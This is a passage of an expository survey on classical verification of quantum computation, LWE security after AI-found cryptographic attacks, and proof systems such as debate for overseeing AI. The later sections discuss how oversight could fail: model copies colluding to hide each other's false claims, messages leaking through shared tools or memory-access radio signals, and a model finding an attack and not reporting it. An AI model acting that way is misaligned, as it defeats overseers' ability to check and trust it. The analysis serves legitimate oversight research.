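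Combined with the protocol from April, this gives the first oracle relative to which two provers can prove more than one prover can, which answers a question Fortnow raised in a 1989 thesis. Bouland and colleagues also found an oracle relative to which a problem has short certificates but no doubly efficient protocol. They add a second table to the original oracle, with one marked entry at a random position if the answer is "yes" and none if it is "no". The position is a certificate that anyone can check with one query. A quantum computer can work out the answer from the two functions, but finding the marked entry takes exponentially many queries.

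### A checkable problem beyond the polynomial hierarchy

In a paper from October, Mantri constructed an oracle and a problem outside the polynomial hierarchy that a single efficient quantum prover can solve exactly, and whose answers it can prove to a classical verifier. The polynomial hierarchy is an extension of NP. An NP claim has the form "there is a string that passes this check". The hierarchy also includes claims such as "there is a string y such that, for every string z, the pair passes this check", with any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". Before this paper, nobody had shown, even with an oracle, that an efficient quantum prover could prove answers to a problem outside the hierarchy.

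The problem modifies recursive Fourier sampling. Each node of the tree has a secret s and two tables. The code table lists s·x for every x, and the data table can contain anything. The node's value is the data table's entry at position s. If the secret is 10, for example, the code table reads 0, 0, 1, 1 for the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the node's value is the third entry of the data table. Every entry in both tables is the value of a smaller node, and the oracle stores only the bottom level.

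The prover again names the secret. The verifier tests it at three random positions in the code table and checks the data entry that the secret selects. The tests miss a wrong secret with probability at most 125/512, as in McKague's protocol. If the secret is right but the claimed value is wrong, the claim about the data entry must be false, and the verifier pursues that claim instead. The soundness error is at most ¼. Because the verifier tests all claims on the same level together, the conversation takes only two messages per level.

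The free data table makes the lower bound possible. Changing a single answer at the bottom can reverse the value at the top, but the position of that answer depends on the secrets at every level. Computations in the polynomial hierarchy translate into circuits with a constant number of layers, and Mantri proves that the change affects the output of such a circuit with exponentially small probability. Nobody has proved the same for ordinary recursive Fourier sampling, which uses a fixed function g instead of the data table.

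### Exact quantum computation

The quantum algorithm for Forrelation sometimes errs, so one might wonder whether the September result depends on those errors. In November, Oral and Podder (2026), in *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, showed that it does not. In their version, the forrelation is always exactly +½ or −½, so the one-query algorithm accepts with probability p = ¾ or p = ¼. A standard technique called amplitude amplification uses three queries to change this probability to

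p(3 − 4p)²,

which is 0 for ¾ and 1 for ¼. The quantum computer is then always right.

The hard part was producing functions with exactly these values without leaving a trace that a verifier could detect. Once f is fixed, each value of g has a certain weight in the forrelation. Oral and Podder group positions of equal weight, adjust how many values in each group are positive until the total is exact, and choose the positive positions within each group at random. Relative to a single oracle, the resulting problem has no interactive proof and lies outside the polynomial hierarchy. Mantri's problem is also exactly solvable and outside the hierarchy, yet it has an efficient proof, so neither property determines whether a single prover can convince a classical verifier.

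According to the disclosures in these three papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 models supplied the first proof idea for Bouland and colleagues, contributed substantially to Mantri's lower bound, and generated Oral and Podder's final construction and its proof. The researchers say they then revised all of this material.

### What remains possible

These results rule out any single-prover protocol for all of BQP that would still work if the circuits could call an arbitrary oracle. So no relativizing argument can extend McKague's or Mantri's recursive tests to every quantum computation, or reduce the April protocol's two provers to one.

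A protocol may still exist if it uses something specific about ordinary gates, as sum-check does by turning a circuit into a polynomial, and as Mahadev's protocol does in its own way. Shamir proved IP = PSPACE despite Fortnow and Sipser's earlier oracle result. The new protocol would also have to work without the exact answers that sum-check requires and a quantum computer cannot give. As of early December 2026, nobody has found such a protocol.

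Proving that no such protocol exists would be harder still. If classical computers could efficiently solve every problem in BQP, the verifier could redo the computation and would not need a prover. An impossibility proof would therefore have to show that quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones. That would separate P, the class of problems that classical computers solve in polynomial time, from PSPACE, which no one has done.

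## What each protocol assumes and costs

Holler and Natarajan compared seven protocols for classical verifiers by their total resources, which combine the prover's running time and gates, the EPR pairs and the classical messages. Their figures include the repetitions each protocol needs to separate true claims from false ones by a fixed margin. Earlier sections explained five of them. One of the remaining two protocols, by Alexandru Gheorghiu, Elham Kashefi and Petros Wallden (2015), uses CHSH games to replace the secret qubits in a blind, measurement-based protocol. The other, by Jiayu Zhang (2022), makes a single prover prepare such qubits itself, and its proof treats a hash function as perfectly random.

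The table adds two protocols whose verifiers handle qubits. Here g is the number of gates in the circuit, n is the number of qubits, and λ is the security parameter. The last column gives values for a circuit with a million gates and 1,000 qubits, leaving out constants and all factors that depend on λ.

| Protocol | Provers | Rounds | Assumption | Blind? | Total resources | A million gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
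| Broadbent | 1 | Grow with depth | Verifier prepares qubits correctly | No | g | 10⁶ |
| Morimae and Fitzsimons | 1 | One message | Verifier measures qubits correctly | No | g³ to g⁷ | 10¹⁸ to 10⁴² |
| Reichardt and colleagues | 2 | Polynomial | Provers don't communicate | Yes | At least g⁸¹⁹² | 10⁴⁹¹⁵² |
| Gheorghiu and colleagues | 2 | Polynomial | Provers don't communicate | Yes | At least g²⁰⁴⁸ | 10¹²²⁸⁸ |
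| Grilo | 2 | 1 | Provers don't communicate | No | At least order n·g² | 10¹⁵ |
| Coladangelo and colleagues | 2 | Grow with depth (leash) or 2 (dog-walker) | Provers don't communicate | Leash only | g log g | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Mahadev | 1 | 2 | LWE | No | poly(λ)·g³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Zhang | 1 | Grow with depth | LWE and an ideal hash function | No | poly(λ)·g | 10⁶ |
| Holler and Natarajan | 1 | Grow with depth | LWE | No | poly(λ, log g)·g | 10⁶ |

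The range for Morimae and Fitzsimons reflects two ways to run the energy test. The simpler one measures one energy term per history state. It needs about g⁶ copies of the state, and each copy takes about g gates to prepare, for a total of about g⁷ gates. Mahadev's protocol runs the same kind of test through cryptography, so a total of g³ allows only about g² copies, and the test would have to measure many terms at once on each copy.

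Between 2012 and 2017, the exponent for two provers fell from at least 8,192 to 1, apart from a logarithmic factor. Most of the improvement came from tests whose error doesn't grow with the number of qubits. Zhang's figure, however, counts operations in a measurement-based computation. Holler and Natarajan point out that translating an ordinary circuit into that form, on a fixed network of qubits, increases its size by a polynomial factor.

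### What the formulas leave out

On a machine that runs a million gates per second, 10¹⁸ gates take about 32,000 years, 10¹⁵ take about 32 years, and 2 × 10⁷ take 20 seconds. These times are enough to rule out some protocols for a circuit of this size, but not to establish that the others are practical.

Constants can be large even in the linear protocols. The 2,240 rounds of Broadbent's protocol turn one second of computing into 37 minutes. In Holler and Natarajan's protocol, a prover that scores within ε of the best rate can differ detectably from the ideal by about √ε. Ignoring further constants, keeping that difference to at most 5 percent requires an ε of 0.0025. Estimating the pass rate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, or 160,000. The protocol would still be more efficient than Mahadev's above about 400 gates if both had the same factor in λ and Mahadev's had no hidden constant.

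The factor in λ is harder to judge, because neither formula specifies the polynomial. If it were λ³, a security parameter of 128 would make the factor about two million. Holler and Natarajan keep this factor small by letting λ grow only as a power of log g, which is safe only if LWE resists sub-exponential-time attacks.

Total resources are also a poor guide to how much memory a protocol needs. Holler and Natarajan's prover must prepare more than five qubits for every one the computation will use, and store them while the verifier decrypts the results. A circuit with a million T gates therefore requires storing over five million qubits. Broadbent's verifier can send its qubits one at a time, so its prover needs little more memory than the circuit itself.

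Mahadev's prover needs even more qubits. With Kitaev's clock, the history state of a million-gate circuit has about a million clock qubits, and the prover commits to each with a separate function. If each commitment takes 1,000 qubits, committing to a single history state takes about a billion.

That figure of 1,000 comes from Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues' estimate for a convincing claw-based test, which checks only that a device is quantum. Their circuit has 100,000 layers, so it could contain up to 100 million gates. The test therefore needs ten times the logical qubits and perhaps a hundred times the gates that Hangleiter expects of the next error-corrected machines.

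Error correction further increases the number of qubits needed. At Hangleiter's range of 10 to 100 physical qubits per logical qubit, the claw-based test would need 10,000 to 100,000 physical qubits, and Mahadev's protocol for a million gates would need 10 to 100 billion. The range for Mahadev's protocol is probably too low, because longer computations need logical qubits with lower error rates, and each of those takes more physical qubits.

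### When an assumption fails

The verifier usually cannot detect a broken assumption, because it checks only the messages it receives, and a prover that has broken the assumption can generally produce messages that pass.

If the verifier's device in Broadbent's protocol leaks the keys of the one-time pad, the prover can recognise the test rounds, pass all of them, and cheat in the others. A device that merely prepares qubits badly is less dangerous because it makes tests fail. The verifier notices the failures, although it can't tell whether its device or the prover caused them.

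The measure-only protocol fails if the prover can predict which qubits the verifier will measure. The prover could then send two qubits that always give the required sign, whatever the circuit does. Even an honest prover passes only 71.4 percent of the time in the three-gate example, so passing every time could reveal the cheating, but a dishonest prover could avoid this by deliberately failing as often as an honest one.

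Two provers that communicate can likewise imitate the ideal CHSH score, so only physical separation and unpredictable questions protect the verifier.

In the cryptographic protocols, a prover that can solve LWE during the test can pass with a false claim. Protocols that assume an idealised hash function can also fail if the prover finds a pattern in the real function, because it could then search for commitments that lead to convenient questions. The verifier would not notice either attack.

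LWE is at least falsifiable in Barhoush and colleagues' sense, meaning that an attacker who breaks it can prove that it is broken. But this warns the verifier only if the attacker comes forward.

### How secure is learning with errors?

LWE has come under unusually heavy attack, much of it by AI models. The protocols described here use plain LWE, in which the coefficients of the equations are independent random numbers, so a new result affects them only if it applies to that version.

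The most direct challenge to the LWE assumption came in April 2024, when Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that appeared to solve LWE in polynomial time whenever the modulus exceeds the errors by a large enough polynomial factor. If correct, it would have broken Mahadev's protocol too, because LWE gets easier as the errors shrink relative to the modulus, and the protocol uses smaller relative errors. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen could not fix it and withdrew the claim.

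Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem instead of LWE, and the attack exploits a symmetry of HAWK's own lattice. The attack still takes exponential time and does not carry over to LWE.

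The HAWK result weakens one common argument for trusting LWE, that experts have studied it for years without breaking it. Anthropic later searched for a better attack on plain LWE and found none, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence for plain LWE. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched. When Anthropic asked Claude to attack the cipher AES, Claude first reported that there was nothing to find. After a researcher insisted, it found an attack on a weakened, seven-round version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best attack known before. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they put in.

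Checking such results can also take longer than finding them. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES attack requires too much computation to run. Claude found it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right.

### Faster attacks that remain slow

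Small errors have long made LWE easier. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) cites sub-exponential attacks on such cases from 2011 and 2015. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, extended the proven attacks on plain LWE. For N unknowns, the new algorithm takes time

2^(Θ(N / ln ln N)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. One of the cases it covers has errors of polynomial size and a modulus larger than any polynomial, which is the kind of combination that Mahadev's proof requires. The saving is small, however, because ln ln N grows extremely slowly. It is about 1.9 for a thousand unknowns and 2.6 for a million. Mahadev's protocol needs only that no polynomial-time attack exists, so its assumption survives. So does the stronger one behind Holler and Natarajan's quasilinear cost.

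In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerned 3-SAT, the puzzle of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve at most three bits. It held that solving 3-SAT with N bits takes at least 2^(εN) steps for some fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms take

2^(O(N log log N / √log N))

steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that most lower bounds based on the old hypothesis survive with slightly smaller exponents under an older conjecture from 1990. That conjecture is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are consistent with it.

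The case for LWE's security rests on lattice problems and the failure of known attacks, and has never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A faster 3-SAT algorithm can still help an attacker, because LWE equations can be written as conditions on bits. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with "a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives such an attack. It starts with structured LWE, in which secrets are made of 0s and 1s and errors come from a small range. Under further assumptions, it extends the method to other variants, including plain LWE.

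This does not endanger any real key. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) extracts the constants from OpenAI's proof. For puzzles with at most a few conditions per bit, the proof guarantees a shorter running time than trying every possibility only if the number of bits and conditions, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

### The attack on structured lattices

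The most serious result so far concerns structured LWE, which saves space by generating many equations from one. For example, if one equation has the coefficients 14, 15, 5 and 2, the next might have −2, 14, 15 and 5. A thousand equations in a thousand unknowns require a million coefficients in plain LWE but only a thousand in structured LWE.

Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits this structure. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size N, CIRG gives its running time as N^(O(log N)). This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. If the time were exactly N^(log₂ N), an attack would take 2¹²⁸ steps at a block size of about 2,500 and 2²⁵⁶ steps at 65,536. Doubling the security level from 128 to 256 bits would therefore require blocks about 26 times larger, compared with twice as large for an attack that takes exponential time.

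The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are in use to protect traffic and signatures, both rely on structured LWE. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that their blocks are much too small for the attack to be worthwhile. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations for the smallest versions. Constants often improve, though, and Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that structured LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Plain LWE has apparently not been broken.

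A designer who hoped to shrink Mahadev's functions with structured LWE now has a reason not to, and the main consequence for verification is more communication. Without that structure, with a thousand unknowns and a thousand equations per function and a million committed qubits, the verifier would have to send about 10¹² coefficients instead of 10⁹.

### The statement of 5 December

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are harder to assess, because the companies are withholding their methods. They say the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This is indirect evidence that plain LWE is safe too. According to Ryan, the most practical attacks on structured lattices do not use the structure, so a practical attack on plain LWE would probably have affected those standards.

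We can't tell from the announcement whether the claw-based test that uses x² mod N is still reliable. It relies on factoring being hard for classical computers, and the companies have not said which algorithms are affected. If factoring were affected, a classical program could pass as a quantum computer.

The companies found these weaknesses "in recent months" and told the American government before the public. Before the public knew, a prover with access to the findings could have exploited any protocol that relied on the affected algorithms, and the verifier would have had no warning.

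## Proof systems for tasks that depend on human judgement

In the quantum protocols, a circuit defines the right answer. Many tasks for AI systems have no right answer defined in this way, because whether a contract is fair or a study is sound depends partly on human judgement. AI safety researchers can still describe the oversight of such tasks as a proof system. The AI model is the prover, a person with little time is the verifier, and human judgement is an oracle, meaning that anyone can query it without being able to inspect how it works.

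Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. A person can judge any single passage, but having experts read the whole contract every time the model needs feedback would cost too much. In their formal version, the task is a set of written instructions, some of which put a yes-or-no question to an oracle that represents human judgement. The verifier puts its questions to real people, while the prover relies on predictions of what people would say. The main expense is getting people's answers, so in a useful protocol the verifier asks far fewer questions than the task contains.

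### Why a proof should relativize

The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes, meaning that it works with any oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote this claim in *How to Avoid Debate* and look for ways to meet the requirement with a single prover.

Sum-check requires evaluating a formula at numbers other than 0 and 1. Suppose each bit records whether a contract contains a certain clause. A person can judge the contract with or without the clause, but not a contract in which the clause's bit is 7. The person might answer anyway, but their answers to many such questions would not fit a single low-degree polynomial, and sum-check fails unless they do.

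This rules out sum-check for tasks that involve human judgement, but the general rule is stricter than necessary. A proof that relativizes has to work even with oracles that researchers built to defeat it, such as the forrelated functions. Human judgement is more regular than these oracles. Similar texts usually get similar verdicts, and models can learn to predict many of those verdicts. A protocol that exploited such regularities could work for people and still fail for an arbitrary oracle. The rule also doesn't apply to tasks without human judgement, such as factoring.

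Relativizing is not enough either. The two-prover protocol from April works with every oracle, but its honest provers are probably not efficient. An oracle's answers are also correct by definition, whereas people make mistakes. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson raises the more basic difficulty that theorems like IP = PSPACE require a mathematical statement of what the verifier wants to check, and nobody has one for an AI system that does what people want. Treating judgement as an oracle makes this problem smaller, because only the rules for combining the judgements have to be precise, but someone still has to write rules whose outcome people would endorse.

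### A quantum circuit with one human gate

Bouland and colleagues name two ingredients of Mahadev's protocol that do not relativize. One is the hardness of LWE, since some oracles would let the prover solve the LWE equations. The other is the translation of every circuit into an XZ Hamiltonian whose terms each act on only a few qubits.

Suppose one gate of the circuit is a human opinion. It acts on qubits that spell out a text, and it flips the sign of every text to which a certain person would object. LWE is probably still hard, because someone's opinion of a text is little help with noisy equations. The Hamiltonian is a bigger problem. If the text has two bits and the person objects only to 11, the gate equals

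½ ( I⊗I + Z⊗I + I⊗Z − Z⊗Z ).

Each of the four coefficients depends on all four opinions. A text of 100 bits, about a dozen letters, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) coefficients, and each is an average over as many opinions. The verifier therefore can't work out which products to measure or what sign to expect. Aaronson and colleagues see the failure of earlier protocols that use this translation as evidence that it does not relativize for classical verifiers.

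If a gate only flips signs, the verifier can avoid this step by measuring the whole text in the Z basis and the relevant clock qubit in the X basis, then asking the person about the one text that comes up. But a person can't give an opinion on a superposition of texts, so the honest prover has to replace the person with a program that predicts their opinions. Each wrong prediction damages the history state. If η is the probability that measuring the text gives one for which the program's prediction is wrong, the gate adds 2η/(g + 1) to the energy. For 1,000 gates, this exceeds the lowest energy of a rejecting circuit once η is above about 0.06 percent. The verifier could instead accept the program as the definition of the right answer. The gate would then be an ordinary circuit, but the protocol would check agreement with the program rather than with the person.

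Broadbent's protocol fails more directly, because its prover computes on qubits encrypted with a one-time pad. The person would have to judge randomly scrambled texts. Aaronson and colleagues leave open whether any cryptographic protocol with a single efficient prover relativizes.

### Debate

In their 2018 debate proposal, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei added a second prover that disputes the first one's claims. They showed that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by watching two provers with unlimited computing power debate it, and this result relativizes. Every such problem amounts to whether the first player can force a win in some two-player game, and the provers play the two sides. The judge just has to check who won the finished game, so it queries the oracle only on ordinary strings of bits, never on inputs containing values such as 7.

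The second prover in a debate has a different role from Bob in the CHSH game. The quantum protocols work even if both provers cheat together, as long as they can't communicate during the protocol. Debaters can read each other's messages, but the guarantee requires one of them to argue for the truth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues made debate doubly efficient, so that the honest prover needs little more computing power than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In their basic protocol, the first prover states what the calculation looks like at its midpoint. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the second prover chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until one step is left. A dispute over a million steps takes about 20 rounds, and the verifier checks only the last remaining step, asking a person at most one question.

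A variant called cross-examination needs fewer rounds. The parties can question separate copies of each model, which do not see one another's answers, so any false answers have to be consistent across copies. The first prover writes out the whole calculation, the second identifies one faulty step, and the verifier reads only that step.

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle's answers as random. In a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, one prover might exclude a study and predict that 75 percent of people would call it flawed. If the other prover objects, the verifier asks a sample of people. The first prover wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75 percent.

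The number of judgements this takes does not depend directly on the length of the task, but it grows with the square of K, a measure of the task's sensitivity. If every answer's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by at most Kδ. Even for K = 1, the protocol as written takes about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because it tests the prover's prediction to within 1/600. Better constants would reduce this number, but an ordinary survey with that margin of error would still need about 346,000 answers. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, and debate then saves no human judgements.

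### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly efficient debate applies only if there is a written argument that a person could, in principle, check from beginning to end. Without one, a dishonest debater can use what Beth Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument. Such an argument takes little time to produce, but an honest opponent could need exponential time to find its flaw.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is the product of two 1,024-bit primes. The debater argues that no number up to the square root divides it, and splits this into one claim about the lower half of the range and another about the upper half. The opponent can quickly show that the number is not prime with a standard test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To win, the opponent has to say which half contains a factor, then which half of that half, and so on for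 about 1,000 splits. If it guesses wrong even once, all the remaining claims are true and it loses. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know the factors either. In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but many real disputes have no such test.

In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the second prover an easier job. The first prover still splits its claim into parts, but the second, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. To win, the first prover has to show that an estimate is inaccurate. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each half a 50 percent chance of containing no factor. The dishonest prover can't improve on those estimates without finding the factor.

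An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires further assumptions. AISI notes that the proof requires the prover to estimate probabilities accurately, so that it can choose which part to pursue. The conclusion must also not depend on tiny changes in the estimates, a condition the factoring argument fails. If the number is prime, a dishonest estimator can give each of the roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ possible factors a chance of 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. These chances add up to one expected factor, and no check of a single candidate would refute that estimate. The protocol therefore stops the false claim in this example but can't establish the corresponding true one. The protocol also drops counterarguments, and AISI lists restoring them as an open problem.

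### One prover for tasks that tolerate errors

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. However, a single prover is not enough for some tasks. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) consider calculations of t steps that can query a random oracle. They prove that no argument system can check all of them with a number of verifier queries that grows more slowly than t, even if the system is interactive and only has to be secure against efficient cheating provers.

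The difficulty arises when the result depends on every answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether an odd number of a contract's 10,000 clauses are ambiguous. One false answer about a single clause reverses the result, and a verifier that checks 100 random answers has only a 1 percent chance of finding it.

Chen and colleagues therefore consider tasks that are ε-robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition takes into account how a wrong answer changes them. For such tasks, a single prover can convince the verifier as follows:

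1. The prover carries out the task, lists every question with its answer, and sends a short hash that commits it to the list.
2. The prover shows that the committed list follows the instructions and leads to the claimed result. It uses a short cryptographic argument that Joe Kilian devised in 1992, which takes the listed answers as given.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to people.

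If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 2/ε answers misses every error with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14 percent. If fewer are wrong, the errors can't change the result. For ε = 1 percent, the verifier asks 200 questions. With 1,375 questions, the chance of missing every error falls below one in a million, whether the task has 10,000 questions or ten million.

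This protocol relies on a secure hash function, but two of the others are proof systems and need no cryptography. The table compares the four protocols, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here D is the depth of the calculation, d is the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers, and 2^(−σ) is the soundness error.

| Type of task | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
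|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with questions independent of earlier answers | Any prover | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, with questions that depend on earlier answers | Any prover | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, using a hash function | Efficient provers | 1/ε | Constant |
| Any task whose oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Efficient provers | 1 | Logarithmic |

The last protocol needs no robustness because it uses the oracle's structure. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers, so that G(1) is the first question, F(1) is its answer, and so on. If every answer is right, F(z) equals the oracle's value at G(z) for all z. The verifier picks a random number u and checks whether F(u) equals the oracle's value at G(u). With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 128-bit numbers, a false F passes with probability below one in 10³⁰.

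But G(u) is almost never a real question, so this protocol has the same difficulty with people as sum-check. It suits databases better, because any table of bits extends to a low-degree polynomial. Even then, the value of the standard extension at a random point generally depends on every entry in the table, so answering a single query can take a lot of work, which someone the verifier trusts has to do.

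Robustness is therefore the useful condition for human judgement, but many important tasks don't have it. Contracts are the main example in both papers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. If one bad clause in 10,000 makes a contract unacceptable, the verdict can depend on a single answer. Then ε has to be below 0.01 percent, and the verifier would have to ask more than 20,000 questions, over twice the number of clauses.

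Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered human errors, but not against a prover that concentrates its false answers on one clause. If a task has 10,000 clauses and asks about each one 11 times, six false answers out of 110,000, a smaller fraction than one in 10,000, are enough to reverse one majority. Debate handles this better, because the second prover can point to the bad clause. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise redundancy and which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

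Their verifier also has the instructions for the task and lacks only the time to follow them. They don't yet have a protocol for tasks that people would not know how to do.

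## Which conditions hold for overseeing superhuman AI

The quantum protocols depend on several conditions. The verifier has a precise claim to check and equipment it can trust, something limits what the prover can do, and the prover can't tell tests from real work. In some protocols, good answers also reveal what happens inside the device. Each condition has a counterpart in overseeing AI, but researchers have discussed only some of these counterparts. Comparisons here without a named source are inferences from the protocols.

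### Is quantum computing relevant at all?

Sevilla and Moreno (2019) argue in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* that a deep understanding of quantum computing is unlikely to help alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want. They expect alignment to develop like computer chess, where researchers first stated the problem formally, then found solutions in theory, and later made them practical. They think alignment still lacks a formal statement, and that quantum computing has only helped solve problems faster when they already had one. They conclude that alignment researchers can treat a quantum computer as a very fast ordinary computer. They add that an AI design isn't really safe if its safety depends on the AI lacking computing power.

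They allow for a few exceptions. For example, an overseer with a quantum computer could run checks that are too hard for an AI without one, and an AI with a quantum computer could hide information in a quantum state that nobody can read without disturbing it. They cite Mahadev's work only as a sign that quantum computations are hard to verify.

One reply is that this argument covers only quantum hardware. The verification protocols are also an example of a weak party checking a strong one, and an overseer could borrow their methods without owning a quantum computer. The two fields already share some mathematics, since whether a proof works with every oracle matters both for Gottesman's problem and for tasks that depend on human judgement. Still, the debate protocols and the single-prover protocols by Chen and colleagues come from the classical theory of interactive proofs, and designing them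 did not require quantum mechanics. The lack of a formal statement of alignment, which is Sevilla and Moreno's main point, is also a problem for any attempt to use interactive proofs.

### A claim precise enough to check

Aaronson ran into this problem when he took leave from quantum computing to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that the company hoped a person could act as the verifier and an AI as the prover, but that he could never turn this into more than an analogy. He gave the example of a superintelligent alien that wants to convince us that White can always win at chess. A short conversation would be enough because the claim is mathematical, so the verifier can write the rules of chess as logic gates and turn the gates into polynomials, as sum-check requires. Nobody knows how to do the same for the claim that an AI loves humanity. OpenAI's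 chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, kept asking Aaronson to define goodness in terms of complexity theory, but he made little progress. In a later talk, Aaronson suggested that formalising "this AI will be nice" might be 90 percent of the problem.

Carlson's *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* is more hopeful and calls probabilistic proofs the fundamental method for proving that AI is safe. Carlson worries about a rapid succession of AI systems, each far more powerful than the last. If each of 20 generations had to prove that the next was safe, with a soundness error of one in a million per proof, the chance of any false proof passing would still be at most one in 50,000. But every proof would need a formal definition of "safe", so Aaronson's objection applies here too.

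Many useful tasks have a formal statement. In 2026 anyone could check the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them, and the attack on HAWK by running it. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Software can also have precise requirements, such as "this program never writes to this part of the memory", and a proof of that is equally valid whether a person or an AI wrote it. However, such a proof covers only the stated requirement, so a program could satisfy this one and still delete the user's files.

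### A limit on the prover

A proof system needs no limit on the prover's computing power. *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on this guarantee when it calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI. No system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation. This condition therefore also holds for superhuman AI when the claim can be stated formally and has a proof of practical length.

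Mahadev's protocol depends on the weaker guarantee that LWE is hard. If no fast algorithm for LWE exists, no AI can find one. But if one exists, human researchers may have missed it only because of their own limits. In the attack on HAWK, an AI model found a weakness that expert reviewers had missed.

Overseers could have AI models attack an assumption before relying on it. But the best available attacker may be the model they want to oversee, or a closely related one. That model could find an attack and not report it. Even an honest negative report can be wrong, as when Claude found an attack on reduced AES only after a researcher insisted.

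Limiting an AI's computing power helps against brute force. With 2⁸⁰ operations, a model could try at most one in 280 trillion of the keys of a 128-bit cipher. But this limit doesn't protect against a shortcut that makes trying the keys unnecessary. Limiting what the AI knows is more robust. However intelligent it is, an AI can't decrypt a one-time pad without the key, or predict a random choice that the verifier has not yet made. These limits hold only if the random bits stay secret, which is harder to ensure when the AI also helps to run the computers that generate them.

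### Copies of one model as separated provers

Two copies of an AI model agree on a great deal in advance because they have the same weights, the numbers set by training. Two-prover protocols allow this kind of agreement, which is harmless in those protocols because the verifier has a precise rule for scoring the answers.

Without such a rule, agreement between copies is weak evidence. Suppose ten reviewers each misjudge a contract 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20 percent.

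If both copies in a debate have learned never to expose each other's false claims, the debate fails even if they exchange no messages. The overseer would therefore need debaters with a reason to oppose each other.

Keeping two copies of an AI from exchanging messages is easier in some ways than keeping two quantum devices from doing so. An overseer can run the copies one after the other on the same computer and erase its memory in between, without needing great distances or precise timing. But AI agents often share files, websites and other tools, any of which could carry a message. Even a computer without a network connection can leak information. Security researchers have made one transmit data at mobile-phone frequencies just by controlling how it accessed its memory, and received the signal with a modified phone nearby.

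Overseers can also rewind an AI model, which a classical verifier can't do to a quantum prover. They can ask a question in the middle of a task, restore the model to its state before the question, and ask a different one, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

### Tests that look like real work

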